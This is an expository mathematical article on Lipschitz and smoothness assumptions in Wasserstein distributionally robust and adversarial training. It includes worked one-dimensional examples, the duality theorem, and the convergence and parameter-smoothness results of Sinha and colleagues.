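# Lipschitz continuity assumptions and bounds on how far worst-case feature perturbations can move in robust training

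## Losses, features and limits on how fast functions change

Robust training fits a machine-learning model to perform well on slightly altered data as well as on the data at hand. Ordinary training chooses the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers, written θ) to make the average loss small, where the loss measures how badly the model does on one example. Robust training replaces each example with the nearby version that has the largest loss. Finding that version is generally hard, but it becomes easier if the loss and its slope can change only at a limited rate as the example moves. These limits are called Lipschitz conditions, and they also help to bound how far the worst-case version can lie from the original.

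### Adversarial examples and robust training

Interest in worst cases comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change a model's answer. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the subject to two independent discoveries. Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade classifiers, including neural networks, by solving a minimisation problem for the perturbation. Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the name. As a partial explanation, Szegedy's group bounded how much each layer of a network can amplify a change in its input, and found that the bounds were large. Adversarial perturbations are easy to compute but rarely occur by chance, so testing a model on randomly noisy data reveals little about them.

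Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave robust training its standard form:

minimise over θ: the average over examples (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here x is the input, y its label, L the loss, δ a perturbation and S the set of perturbations an attacker may use, such as all those that change no pixel by more than a fixed amount. The inner maximum corresponds to attacking a given model, and the outer minimum to training a model that withstands the attack. If the inner maximum is small for an example, no allowed perturbation can make the loss on that example large.

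A network's loss, as a function of its input, usually has many separate peaks, and a search that follows the gradient uphill may stop on a low one. Mądry and colleagues ran such a search from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is good evidence about what gradient-based attackers can find, but, as they concede, it does not rule out an isolated higher peak. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, proved that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for networks built from ReLUs, the common units that output max(0, t). A search that misses the highest peak underestimates the worst loss, so a model trained against it may look safer than it is.

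### Perturbing an input and perturbing a feature

A network passes its input through layers, each of which turns one vector into another. An attacker can change the pixels of an image, but a training procedure can also change one of the intermediate vectors. *Learning to Perturb Hidden Representations for Generalizable Deep Learning* (Li, 2026) defines input perturbation as evaluating the whole network at x + δ, and hidden perturbation as leaving x alone and evaluating f(a + δ), where a is the vector at some layer and f is the rest of the network after it. Hidden perturbation then changes the final scores by at most the Lipschitz constant of f times the length of δ. Li infers that perturbations at early layers grow more because they pass through more layers. This holds if the later layers stretch their inputs, but layers that shrink their inputs have the opposite effect.

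Language-model researchers also limit the size of feature perturbations. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes latent adversarial training, which uses 16 gradient steps to find a harmful vector of length below 6 and adds it to the model's internal representations. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model still favours a harmless reply over a harmful one.

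The choice of space changes what a result covers. Inputs produce only some of the vectors that a hidden layer could hold, so a worst-case internal vector may not correspond to any image or sentence. *APEX* (2026), a method that alters a network's activations, aims to probe the network beyond what inputs can produce. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, search over inputs but measure how far each one has moved by the change in the last hidden layer's output. Their theorems describe where that hidden vector ends up, and assume that every vector in the layer's space arises from some input. The definitions below are the same for raw inputs and internal representations, so "feature" and z refer to whichever vector moves, and z0 to its original value.

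### Lipschitz values, gradients and Hessians

Write ‖·‖ for ordinary Euclidean length. In the definition used by Garrigos and Gower (2023), in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*, a function f is L-Lipschitz if

‖f(z) − f(z′)‖ ≤ L ‖z − z′‖ for all z and z′.

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest L that satisfies the Lipschitz condition. For example, f(z) = 3z has Lipschitz constant 3. When f is the loss, the constant is written L0.

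A function has a Lipschitz gradient if its vector of slopes, ∇f, obeys the same kind of inequality:

‖∇f(z) − ∇f(z′)‖ ≤ L_zz ‖z − z′‖ for all z and z′.

A function with a Lipschitz gradient is usually called "smooth", a narrower sense than the word has elsewhere in mathematics. For example, (5/2)z² has slope 5z, so its gradient has Lipschitz constant 5.

The Hessian, ∇²f, is the matrix of second derivatives and describes how the function curves. It is Lipschitz if

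‖∇²f(z) − ∇²f(z′)‖ ≤ L_2 ‖z − z′‖ for all z and z′,

where the length of a matrix means the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. The function z³/6 has second derivative z and so L_2 = 1. Every quadratic has L_2 = 0, because its curvature is the same everywhere.

In practice, one finds these constants by bounding derivatives. Garrigos and Gower prove that a differentiable function is L-Lipschitz exactly when its derivative never exceeds L in size. If the function is L-Lipschitz, every ratio (change in value)/(distance) is at most L in size, and so is the derivative, which is a limit of such ratios. Conversely, if the derivative never exceeds L in size, the mean value inequality limits the function's change between two points to L times the distance between them. Applied to the gradient, the same lemma gives L_zz from a cap on second derivatives, and a cap on third derivatives gives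 L_2 in the same way.

Each condition limits the error of a different approximation. Over a distance r, a Lipschitz function stays within L0·r of its starting value. A function with a Lipschitz gradient stays within L_zz·r²/2 of its tangent at the starting point. The factor of 1/2 comes from integrating the change in slope along the path, which is at most L_zz·t·r after a fraction t of the distance. With a Lipschitz Hessian, the quadratic approximation that matches both slope and curvature at the start is off by at most L_2·r³/6.

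A function can have a bounded slope without bounded curvature, and vice versa. The absolute value |z| never rises or falls faster than 1, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. But its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, so two points on either side of zero can be arbitrarily close while their slopes differ by 2, and no finite L_zz exists. The square z² on the whole line has slope 2z, which changes at the constant rate 2, so L_zz = 2. But that slope grows without limit, so no finite L0 exists. The distinction matters in practice because a ReLU has a kink like that of the absolute value. Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend smooth units, such as sigmoids or exponential linear units, when the inner maximisation needs to be tractable.

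### Convexity and concavity

A function f is convex if the straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph, that is, if

f(tz + (1 − t)z′) ≤ t f(z) + (1 − t) f(z′) for all z, z′ and all t between 0 and 1.

The absolute value is convex. A function is strongly convex with constant μ > 0 if subtracting (μ/2)‖z‖² from it leaves a convex function. For a twice-differentiable function, this means that its second derivative is at least μ in every direction. Half the squared distance, ½‖z − z0‖², is strongly convex with constant 1. The exponential function is convex but not strongly convex, because its second derivative approaches zero as its input goes to −∞.

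A function f is strongly concave if −f is strongly convex. For example, −(3/2)z² is strongly concave with constant 3. A continuous strongly convex function on the whole space has exactly one minimiser, so a continuous strongly concave one has exactly one maximiser. This helps in the search for a worst case, which involves maximising the loss. Convexity makes a loss easier to minimise but does not guarantee a unique maximiser. Second-order growth, a weaker condition than strong convexity, requires only that a function exceed its minimum by at least a positive constant times the squared distance from the minimiser.

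### A worked loss with one feature

The loss ℓ(z) = log(1 + exp(−2z)), with a single number z as its feature and z0 = 1 as the starting point, shows all of these quantities at once. It belongs to a model with one weight, equal to 2, which assigns the correct label the probability s = 1/(1 + exp(−2z)); the loss is −log s. At z0 the probability is 0.881 and the loss 0.127. Differentiating three times gives

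ℓ′(z) = −2(1 − s), ℓ″(z) = 4s(1 − s), ℓ‴(z) = 8s(1 − s)(1 − 2s).

Since s lies strictly between 0 and 1, the slope is less than 2 in size and approaches 2 in size as z falls and the model becomes more confidently wrong, so L0 = 2. The product s(1 − s) is largest at s = ½, where z = 0 and the second derivative equals 1, so L_zz = 1. The third derivative is largest in size at s = ½ ± 1/(2√3), or z about ±0.66, where it reaches 4/(3√3), so L_2 is about 0.77. The gradient at the starting point is −2(1 − 0.881), or about −0.238. The loss is convex because its second derivative is positive everywhere, but it is not strongly convex because that derivative tends to zero in both directions.

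Moving from z0 = 1 to z = 0 shows how tight the bounds are at this distance. The loss rises from 0.127 to 0.693, an increase of 0.566, while the bound from L0 alone is 2, more than three times as large. The tangent at z0 predicts a loss of 0.365, an error of 0.328 against a bound of 0.5. The quadratic approximation predicts 0.575, an error of 0.118 against a bound of 0.128, so the bound from the Hessian condition is nearly tight.

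Much of that looseness arises because the constants above are global. They hold for every pair of points on the line, including regions where the model is badly wrong and the loss is steep. A local constant covers only a stated region. Between z = 0.5 and z = 1.5, the slope of the example never exceeds 0.54 in size, about a quarter of L0. Similarly, z² has no global Lipschitz constant but has constant 6 on the interval from −3 to 3. Local constants give sharper bounds, but using them requires first showing that the perturbed feature stays inside the region.

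The constants also depend on the model's weights. If a weight w > 0 replaces the 2 in the example, the largest slope L0 becomes w, the largest curvature L_zz becomes w²/4, and L_2 becomes about 0.096w³. A constant measured at one point in training may therefore be too small later if the weights grow. A single finite constant can cover all of training only if the weights stay bounded.

### The cost of moving data

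Lipschitz conditions limit what a movement can do to the loss. Robust training also needs a measure of the movement itself, for one example and for a whole dataset. For one example the measure here is the moving cost

c(z, z0) = ½‖z − z0‖².

In general, a moving cost must be non-negative and must be zero for a point that stays put. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey of the field, adds only a mild continuity requirement. Half the squared distance meets these conditions and is also strongly convex in z, which Sinha and colleagues require. Their usual cost omits the half, so a penalty of γ in their scaling corresponds to 2γ here, and a budget of ρ corresponds to ρ/2. For labelled data, both they and Volpi and colleagues make the cost infinite between examples with different labels, so the perturbation can change an image but not its label.

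Comparing two datasets or probability distributions requires a plan for moving one onto the other. The survey compares the distributions to two piles of sand. A coupling specifies how much sand to move from each origin to each destination so that one pile becomes the other. Formally, it is a joint distribution whose marginals are the two given distributions, P and Q. The Wasserstein distance W(P, Q) is the lowest average moving cost over all couplings of P and Q.

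Suppose P puts half its mass at 1 and half at 3, Q puts half at 0 and half at 2, and moving mass costs half the squared distance. One coupling sends 1 to 0 and 3 to 2, at an average cost of ½. Another sends 1 to 2 and 3 to 0, at costs of ½ and 4½, for an average of 2½. A coupling may also split the mass at each point, and the even split costs 1½. The first coupling has the lowest average cost, so W(P, Q) = ½. *An econometrician's guide to optimal transport* (2026) includes the general result that splitting never beats the best one-to-one pairing when both distributions have equally many points of equal weight. Calling W a "distance" is a little loose because squared costs break the triangle inequality. Going from 0 to 2 costs 2 directly but only 1 in two unit steps. The survey's term is "optimal transport discrepancy".

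The Wasserstein ball of radius ρ around P contains every distribution Q with W(P, Q) ≤ ρ. The radius limits perturbations on average, whereas the set S in the formulation of Mądry and colleagues limits each example separately. With ρ = ½, the point at 1 could stay fixed while the point at 3 moved by √2, to about 4.41. The ball also contains distributions on values that never occurred in the data. For that reason, Sinha and colleagues prefer it to divergences such as Kullback–Leibler, which compare probabilities and suit cases where the set of possible values is fixed.

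Instead of fixing a budget for how far features can move, training can subtract a penalty, weighted by γ, from the loss. The robust surrogate is the largest value of loss minus penalty that any move can reach. In the worked example, γ = 4 and the penalty is γ times half the squared distance moved. Moving the feature from 1 to 0 raises the loss by only 0.566 but adds a penalty of 4 × ½ = 2. Moving it from 1 to 0.9 raises the loss by 0.026 and adds a penalty of 0.02, so only the smaller of these two moves increases loss minus penalty.

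## The robust surrogate loss and when its inner maximisation is easy

Suppose a model must perform well under any modest shift in its data. Given the data distribution P and a moving budget ρ, the quantity of interest is

V(ρ) = the largest average loss E_Q[ℓ(z)] over all distributions Q with W(Q, P) ≤ ρ,

where E_Q means the average over z drawn from Q. The search covers every distribution in a Wasserstein ball. Even if the dataset is a single point, there are infinitely many candidates, because the mass at that point can spread anywhere. A duality theorem turns this into a search for one number, the penalty γ, together with a separate maximisation for each data point. Those separate maximisations can still be hard. They become easy when γ exceeds the loss's gradient-Lipschitz constant L_zz.

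### From a ball of distributions to one example at a time

For an example that starts at z0, the robust surrogate is

φ_γ(z0) = max over z of [ ℓ(z) − γ c(z, z0) ].

(If no z reaches the maximum, φ_γ is the least upper bound.) Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, proved that for every ρ > 0

V(ρ) = min over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + E_P[φ_γ(z0)] }.

The right-hand side involves only P, which one can sample from. Sinha and colleagues give the same result for continuous losses and costs, along with a version for a fixed penalty:

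max over Q of { E_Q[ℓ(z)] − γ W(Q, P) } = E_P[φ_γ(z0)].

One half of the theorem follows from the definition of the surrogate, which gives ℓ(z) ≤ φ_γ(z0) + γ c(z, z0) for every pair of points. For any Q in the ball, some coupling moves P onto Q at an average cost of at most ρ. Averaging both sides of the inequality over this coupling gives E_Q[ℓ(z)] ≤ E_P[φ_γ(z0)] + γρ. This holds for every Q in the ball and every γ, so V(ρ) is at most the right-hand side of the theorem, which is the only half needed for robustness certificates.

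The other half shows that some γ closes the gap. The shortest argument, from Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022) in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, treats V as a function of the radius ρ. V never falls as ρ grows, because a larger ball contains the smaller one. V is also concave, because if Q1 lies within radius ρ1 and Q2 within radius ρ2, their equal mixture lies within radius (ρ1 + ρ2)/2 and its average loss is midway between theirs.

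A concave curve is the lower envelope of the straight lines that lie on or above it. Among lines of slope γ, the lowest one on or above V crosses the vertical axis at the largest value of V(ρ) − γρ. Finding that value means choosing a radius and a distribution within it, which is equivalent to choosing any Q to maximise its expected loss minus γ times its moving cost. Choosing Q together with a coupling means deciding where to send the mass at each starting point. Because a penalty on movement replaces the shared limit, the decision at one starting point no longer affects the others. The best plan therefore sends each z0 to a maximiser of ℓ(z) − γ c(z, z0), and the line crosses the axis at E_P[φ_γ(z0)]. At radius ρ its height is γρ + E_P[φ_γ(z0)], and minimising over γ gives V(ρ).

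Replacing "the best plan on average" with "the average of the best moves" requires the destinations to depend on the starting points regularly enough for the averages to exist. Zhang and colleagues prove that the theorem holds at every positive radius exactly when this replacement is valid for every positive γ. Their version allows discontinuous losses and infinite transport costs. The theorem can fail at ρ = 0. Suppose the loss is 0 at the origin and 1 everywhere else, and all the data are at the origin. Then V(0) = 0, but any positive budget allows a tiny move that raises the loss to 1, and the formula gives 1 even at ρ = 0. Gao and Kleywegt (2016) took a more constructive approach in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, using the structure of a worst-case distribution to approximate these problems by ordinary robust optimisation.

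The minimising γ is the slope of V at ρ, the rate at which the worst-case loss rises with the budget. Blanchet and Murthy show that a worst-case plan, if one exists, moves mass only to maximisers of the surrogate and uses the whole budget whenever the minimising γ is positive. The minimising γ can be zero only if the budget is large enough to move all the mass to where the loss is highest.

In the running example, suppose all the data sit at z0 = 1. With γ = 4, the surrogate's maximiser is z ≈ 0.933. The loss there is 0.144 and the penalty is 0.009, so φ_4(1) ≈ 0.135. The move has a transport cost of about 0.00224. With ρ set to that value, the theorem's right-hand side at γ = 4 is 4 × 0.00224 + 0.135 = 0.144. This bound equals the loss at the maximiser, so no distribution in the ball has a higher average loss. At the larger radius ρ = 0.02, the minimising γ falls to about 1.68 and V(ρ) is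 0.184. Keeping γ = 4 gives a valid but looser bound of 0.215.

None of this requires a smooth loss. Blanchet and Murthy apply the theorem to a loss that equals 1 inside a closed region A and 0 outside. If A is the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong, the average loss is the error rate. The surrogate is then 1 − γ × (the cost of reaching A), or zero if that is negative. With γ = 4, the worst case moves every point within about 0.71 of the error region into it and leaves the rest where they are. The formula is simple, but finding the distance from a given image to a network's nearest error can be very hard. Duality moves this difficulty into the surrogate, so whether the surrogate is easy to compute depends on the loss and the cost.

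### Why a large penalty makes the surrogate's objective concave

Let g(z) = ℓ(z) − γ c(z, z0) be the function that the surrogate maximises. Sinha and colleagues build their method on a short calculation about its shape. If the gradient of ℓ has Lipschitz constant L_zz, the loss stays close to its tangent:

ℓ(z′) ≤ ℓ(z) + ⟨∇ℓ(z), z′ − z⟩ + (L_zz/2) ‖z′ − z‖².

Here ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product. If the cost is strongly convex in z with constant 1, it rises above its own tangent by at least a fixed quadratic:

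c(z′, z0) ≥ c(z, z0) + ⟨∇c(z, z0), z′ − z⟩ + ½ ‖z′ − z‖².

For half the squared distance, the second line is an equality. Multiplying it by −γ reverses the inequality, and adding the result to the first line gives

g(z′) ≤ g(z) + ⟨∇g(z), z′ − z⟩ − ((γ − L_zz)/2) ‖z′ − z‖².

When γ > L_zz, the last term is negative, and the inequality is the condition for g to be strongly concave with constant γ − L_zz. This holds because the penalty curves downward at a rate of at least γ, which outweighs the loss's upward curvature of at most L_zz. The loss need not be convex or concave, so the argument covers neural networks. In the running example, L_zz = 1 and γ = 4, so g is strongly concave with constant 3.

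No lower threshold works for every loss with the same L_zz. For example, the loss (5/2)z² has L_zz = 5. At γ = 5 the quadratic terms cancel and leave a linear function of z, which has no maximiser unless z0 = 0. For γ < 5 the surrogate is infinite. A loss such as z⁴, which grows faster than any multiple of the squared distance, makes the surrogate infinite at every penalty and V infinite at every positive radius.

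For some losses, though, the condition can be stricter than necessary. The loss −(5/2)z² also has L_zz = 5, because the constant measures the size of the curvature, whether upward or downward, but g is strongly concave even at γ = 0. Only upward curvature counteracts the penalty's effect. For a twice-differentiable loss, g is strongly concave exactly when the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian ∇²ℓ (the greatest upward curvature in any direction) stays below γ by a fixed amount.

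### Gradient ascent on a strongly concave objective

Strong concavity ensures that g has exactly one maximiser, z*, and no lower peak on which a search could stop. It also makes gradient ascent fast. With half the squared distance as the cost, ∇g(z) = ∇ℓ(z) − γ(z − z0). A gradient step of size 1/γ from the current point z_k simplifies to

z_{k+1} = z0 + ∇ℓ(z_k)/γ.

The gradient of g is zero at z*, so z* satisfies the same equation with z* on both sides. Subtracting one equation from the other and applying the Lipschitz condition gives

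‖z_{k+1} − z*‖ ≤ (L_zz/γ) ‖z_k − z*‖.

Each step multiplies the error by at most L_zz/γ, which is below 1 exactly when the penalty exceeds the threshold. Optimisation researchers call this linear convergence because the number of correct digits grows linearly with the number of steps. If the features must stay in a convex set, such as images with pixel values between 0 and 1, projecting back into the set after each step preserves the bound, because projection onto a convex set never moves two points further apart.

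The running example has L_zz/γ = 1/4. Starting from z0 = 1, the iterates are 0.9404, 0.9339 and 0.9331, against a maximiser of 0.9330. The error shrinks to about a ninth at each step, better than the guaranteed quarter, because the loss near these points has about half its maximum curvature. A penalty four times L_zz guarantees another correct digit about every two steps. A penalty only 10% above L_zz guarantees another digit only about every 24 steps, so the search slows down well before the guarantee disappears.

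Sinha and colleagues use this search inside an ordinary training loop. Their algorithm draws an example, starts gradient ascent from it, and updates the model's parameters with the loss gradient at the resulting point. In their experiments the inner search took 15 steps, and training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other forms of adversarial training. To keep the inner search tractable, they fix γ in advance and accept whatever radius results, since a prescribed radius might require a penalty below the threshold.

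### Networks with kinks

ReLU networks do not satisfy the smoothness assumption, and raising the penalty γ does not fix this. Take the loss max(0, z), a single ReLU, with γ = 4 and starting point z0 = −0.1. The loss is flat at z0, so the gradient of g is zero there, and gradient ascent stays at z0 and returns a surrogate value of 0. But at z = 0.15 the loss is 0.15 and the penalty is 0.125, so the true surrogate value is at least 0.025. A larger γ only narrows the range of starting points with this problem, which are those within 1/(2γ) to the left of the kink at z = 0.

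With many ReLUs, the number of flat and sloping pieces can become very large. Sinha and colleagues prove that the worst-case search is NP-hard using a reduction by Katz and colleagues, who showed how to encode 3-SAT in a ReLU network. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula built from three-term clauses. A solver that could decide whether some perturbation pushes the loss above a given level could therefore decide whether the formula has a solution, and so could a solver that found the largest loss. Nobody has found an algorithm for an NP-hard problem whose running time is polynomial in the size of the input, and finding one would yield polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check.

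The result shows that the problem is hard for some choice of weights. It does not show whether training produces such weights. Sinha and colleagues also cite the result for the penalised surrogate, but their proof covers only a search over a box, in which each coordinate of the perturbation lies between two limits.

Smoothness alone does not make the search easy. The function log(1 + exp(βt))/β is smooth for every β > 0, but as β grows it approaches a ReLU, and its largest curvature, β/4, grows without limit. A smooth network that closely approximates a ReLU network therefore has a very large L_zz and needs a very large penalty.

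### Choosing the moving cost

The calculation above also uses the curvature of the cost. Many attacks on image classifiers limit the largest change to any pixel, which suggests penalising half the squared maximum norm (the size of a vector's largest coordinate). That cost is convex but not strongly convex. With two coordinates and z0 = (0, 0), for example, the cost stays at ½ all the way from (1, 0) to (1, 0.5). If the loss curves upward in the second coordinate near (1, 0), so does g, however large γ is.

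Sinha and colleagues note that their computational guarantee does not cover this cost, and offer a heuristic instead. Plain gradient steps work badly because the penalty acts only on the coordinates that have moved furthest at that point. Their procedure takes a gradient step on the loss alone, then clips every coordinate's displacement at a common level, found by sorting the displacements by size. Handling the penalty this way takes little computation, but the inner maximisation may still have several local maxima.

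The threshold for γ depends on how the cost is scaled. The full squared distance ‖z − z0‖² is strongly convex with constant 2, making g strongly concave once γ exceeds L_zz/2. Sinha and colleagues state their general condition as γ ≥ L_zz, for a cost with constant 1, but use the full squared distance in their experiments, so the penalties given below are twice those they report.

With an infinite cost on label changes, the surrogate becomes a maximisation over the features alone:

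φ_γ(x0, y0) = max over x of [ ℓ(x, y0) − γ c(x, x0) ].

The smoothness of the loss and the strong convexity of the cost then matter only in the directions in which x can move. Giving every change outside one patch of an image an infinite cost likewise confines an attack to that patch. Blanchet and Murthy's theorem assumes finite costs, so it does not cover infinite ones, but the proof by Zhang and colleagues does.

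### Checking the condition on a trained network

L_zz is hard to know exactly for a deep network, so Sinha and colleagues suggest an approximate check that computes the Hessian of the loss at each training point and tests whether the penalty outweighs its upward curvature. They report that for a convolutional network trained on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, strong concavity held for 98% of the training data at their main penalty (about 0.74 in the present scaling) but failed for more than 10% at half that penalty. Demanding more robustness by lowering the penalty therefore weakened the guarantee quite quickly, even on an easy dataset.

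A Hessian at the training point describes the curvature only there, but the guarantee needs the condition to hold everywhere the search might go. In the running example, raising the model's weight from 2 to 9 changes the loss to log(1 + exp(−9z)). With z0 = 1 and γ = 4 as before, the second derivative of the loss at z0 is only about 0.01, so a check there passes easily. But near z = 0, where the model's prediction changes, the second derivative reaches 81/4, or about 20. Gradient ascent from z0 with step 1/γ barely moves, because the model is confidently right at z0 and the gradient there is almost zero. It returns a surrogate value of about 0.0001. The true maximum is at z ≈ −1.25, where the model is confidently wrong. The loss there is 11.25 and the penalty is 10.125, which gives a surrogate value of 1.125.

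Where the condition fails, the duality theorem still holds, but the value of the surrogate becomes uncertain. Silva and Najafirad (2020), in *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness*, point out that heuristic attacks give only a lower bound on the worst loss, while a guarantee needs an upper bound. A few bad examples can invalidate a guarantee about the average. If 2% of the data had a gap like the one in the example, the computed average surrogate would be too low by about 0.02, far more than the loss of 0.0001 at the original point. Still, failing the check does not prove that the search went wrong. Strong concavity is sufficient for finding the maximum, but gradient ascent may also find it without strong concavity. Sinha and colleagues accept that their method is just another heuristic when the penalty is small.

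### The case for smooth activations

Sinha and colleagues tested one of the smooth units they recommend, the exponential linear unit (ELU), which outputs t for positive t and exp(t) − 1 otherwise. Its slope approaches 1 from both sides of zero, so it has no kink, and the slope's rate of change never exceeds 1 in size. Multiplying the exponential part by anything other than the standard scale of 1 would make the slope jump at zero. Even at the standard scale, the second derivative jumps from 1 to 0 there, so a network of ELUs can have a finite L_zz without having a Lipschitz Hessian, whereas sigmoids have both.

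Their very small experiment comparing ELUs with ReLUs trained a network with hidden layers of four and two units to separate points inside a circle from points outside it. With a penalty of 4 in the present scaling, the ELU version met the concavity condition at the training data, and robust training produced a decision boundary with the symmetry of the problem. The same procedure with ReLUs produced an uneven boundary. On MNIST, the ELU network classified at least 99% of test images correctly, so smooth units could achieve high accuracy there, although the experiment had no ReLU network for comparison. These results are weak evidence about large modern networks. The mathematical argument has held up better, and the 2024 survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* still attributes the method's tractability to the strong concavity that a large penalty brings.

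L_zz can be large even when the activations are smooth. In the running example, it grows as w²/4 with the weight w, so a penalty of 4 is enough only while w stays below 4. If training pushes w past 4, the loss is still smooth but the condition fails, and one must either raise the penalty, which gives less robustness, or restrain the weights.

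## Lipschitz conditions that link features and parameters

Gradient ascent finds the worst-case feature for one setting of the model's parameters. Training then changes the parameters, and the worst-case feature moves. The outer loop of robust training has to minimise the average surrogate

F(θ) = E_P[φ_γ(θ; z0)],

where φ_γ now has θ as an argument because the loss depends on it. Gradient descent on F needs a gradient that the trainer can compute and a limit on how fast that gradient changes. If ∇F has Lipschitz constant L, a step of size α against the gradient lowers F by at least α(1 − αL/2)‖∇F‖², so any step size below 2/L makes progress. A kink removes this guarantee. On the function |θ|, for example, steps of size 0.1 starting from θ = 0.05 alternate between −0.05 and 0.05 forever.

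### Four constants

Sinha and colleagues obtain both properties from four Lipschitz conditions on the loss, which hold for all θ, θ′, z and z′:

‖∇_θ ℓ(θ; z) − ∇_θ ℓ(θ′; z)‖ ≤ L_θθ ‖θ − θ′‖

‖∇_z ℓ(θ; z) − ∇_z ℓ(θ; z′)‖ ≤ L_zz ‖z − z′‖

‖∇_θ ℓ(θ; z) − ∇_θ ℓ(θ; z′)‖ ≤ L_θz ‖z − z′‖

‖∇_z ℓ(θ; z) − ∇_z ℓ(θ′; z)‖ ≤ L_zθ ‖θ − θ′‖.

Ordinary training needs only L_θθ, which limits the step size when the data are fixed. L_zz sets the penalty above which the inner maximisation is easy. If the inner search stops at a distance d from the worst case, the error in the parameter gradient is at most L_θz·d, where L_θz is a cross constant. The other cross constant, L_zθ, limits how much a parameter update can change the loss gradient with respect to the feature, and so how far the worst case can shift. If the loss has continuous second derivatives, the two cross constants are equal because both come from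 the same matrix of mixed derivatives.

In the running example, the weight 2 becomes the parameter θ and the loss becomes log(1 + exp(−θz)). Its mixed second derivative is at most about 1.10 in absolute value for any weight and feature. The other two second derivatives are bounded only under restrictions. The curvature in z reaches θ²/4, which has no upper limit if the weight can be arbitrarily large, and the curvature in θ equals z²/4 at θ = 0, which has no upper limit if features can be arbitrarily large. Keeping the weight between 1 and 3 bounds both curvatures, with L_zz = 2.25 and L_θθ ≈ 0.44. The penalty γ = 4 then exceeds L_zz by 1.75.

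### Why the surrogate is smooth in the parameters

When γ exceeds L_zz, Lemma 1 of Sinha and colleagues gives three results:

- The worst-case feature moves by at most L_zθ/(γ − L_zz) per unit change in the parameters.
- The surrogate's gradient is the ordinary loss gradient taken at the worst-case feature: ∇_θ φ_γ(θ; z0) = ∇_θ ℓ(θ; z*(θ)).
- That gradient is Lipschitz in θ with constant L_φ = L_θθ + L_θz L_zθ/(γ − L_zz).

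To prove the first, take two parameter settings θ1 and θ2, with worst-case features z1 and z2. Write g1 and g2 for the corresponding inner objectives, loss minus penalty, and λ for γ − L_zz, the constant with which both are strongly concave. Since z2 maximises g2,

g2(z2) ≥ g2(z1) + (λ/2)‖z2 − z1‖².

Strong concavity also keeps g2 below its tangent at z1:

g2(z2) ≤ g2(z1) + ⟨∇g2(z1), z2 − z1⟩ − (λ/2)‖z2 − z1‖².

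Combining the two gives λ‖z2 − z1‖² ≤ ⟨∇g2(z1), z2 − z1⟩. The gradient of g1 is zero at its own maximiser z1, so subtracting it changes nothing:

λ‖z2 − z1‖² ≤ ⟨∇g2(z1) − ∇g1(z1), z2 − z1⟩.

The penalty has the same gradient in both terms, so it cancels. This leaves the change in ∇_z ℓ at a fixed feature as the parameters go from θ1 to θ2, which has norm at most L_zθ‖θ1 − θ2‖. Dividing by λ‖z2 − z1‖ gives the first result. If the features must stay in a convex set, ∇g1(z1) may be nonzero, but its inner product with z2 − z1 is at most zero, so the subtraction is still valid.

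The second result is a case of Danskin's theorem, which gives the slope of a maximum. Because z1 is an available choice at θ2, and z2 at θ1, the change in the surrogate lies between two changes in the ordinary loss:

ℓ(θ2; z1) − ℓ(θ1; z1) ≤ φ_γ(θ2) − φ_γ(θ1) ≤ ℓ(θ2; z2) − ℓ(θ1; z2).

By the first result, z2 approaches z1 as θ2 approaches θ1. Both outer expressions then equal ⟨∇_θ ℓ(θ1; z1), θ2 − θ1⟩ to first order, so ∇_θ ℓ(θ1; z1) is the surrogate's gradient. Training code can therefore treat the worst-case feature as a fixed input, without differentiating through the search that found it.

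The third result follows by changing one argument at a time. Moving the feature from z1 to z2 changes the parameter gradient by at most L_θz‖z1 − z2‖, and moving the parameters from θ1 to θ2 changes it by at most L_θθ‖θ1 − θ2‖. Using the first result to bound ‖z1 − z2‖ gives L_φ.

With weights between 1 and 3, the running example has a drift bound of 1.10/1.75, or about 0.63 per unit of weight, and L_φ ≈ 1.13. Raising the weight from 2 to 2.1 moves the worst-case feature from 0.9330 to 0.9354, a shift of 0.0024, while the bound allows 0.063. The bound is loose because it assumes the largest tilt and curvature anywhere, but near z0 the model is confident and the loss is nearly flat. The surrogate's gradient at θ = 2 is −0.125, compared with −0.119 for the ordinary loss, so the robust update raises the weight slightly more.

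### The bilinear loss

No smaller constants would work for every loss, as the bilinear loss ℓ(θ; z) = θz shows. Its slope in θ is z and its slope in z is θ, so L_θθ = L_zz = 0 and both cross constants equal 1. Maximising θz − (γ/2)(z − z0)² gives

z* = z0 + θ/γ and φ_γ(θ; z0) = θz0 + θ²/(2γ).

The worst-case feature z* moves by 1/γ per unit of θ. The surrogate's slope is z0 + θ/γ, which equals z*, as it must by Danskin's theorem, so the slope also changes at the rate 1/γ. Both rates equal the lemma's bounds.

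Now replace the penalty with a fixed radius r, as in standard adversarial training. The worst loss over all z within r of z0 is

θz0 + r|θ|,

which has a kink at θ = 0. For negative θ the worst-case feature is z0 − r, and for positive θ it is z0 + r. Under a penalty, the displacement θ/γ shrinks to zero as the loss stops depending on the feature, and then grows in the other direction. Under a fixed radius, the feature moves the full distance r however weakly the loss depends on it, so it has to jump by 2r when θ changes sign. The inner problem is concave in both cases, but only the penalty makes it strongly concave.

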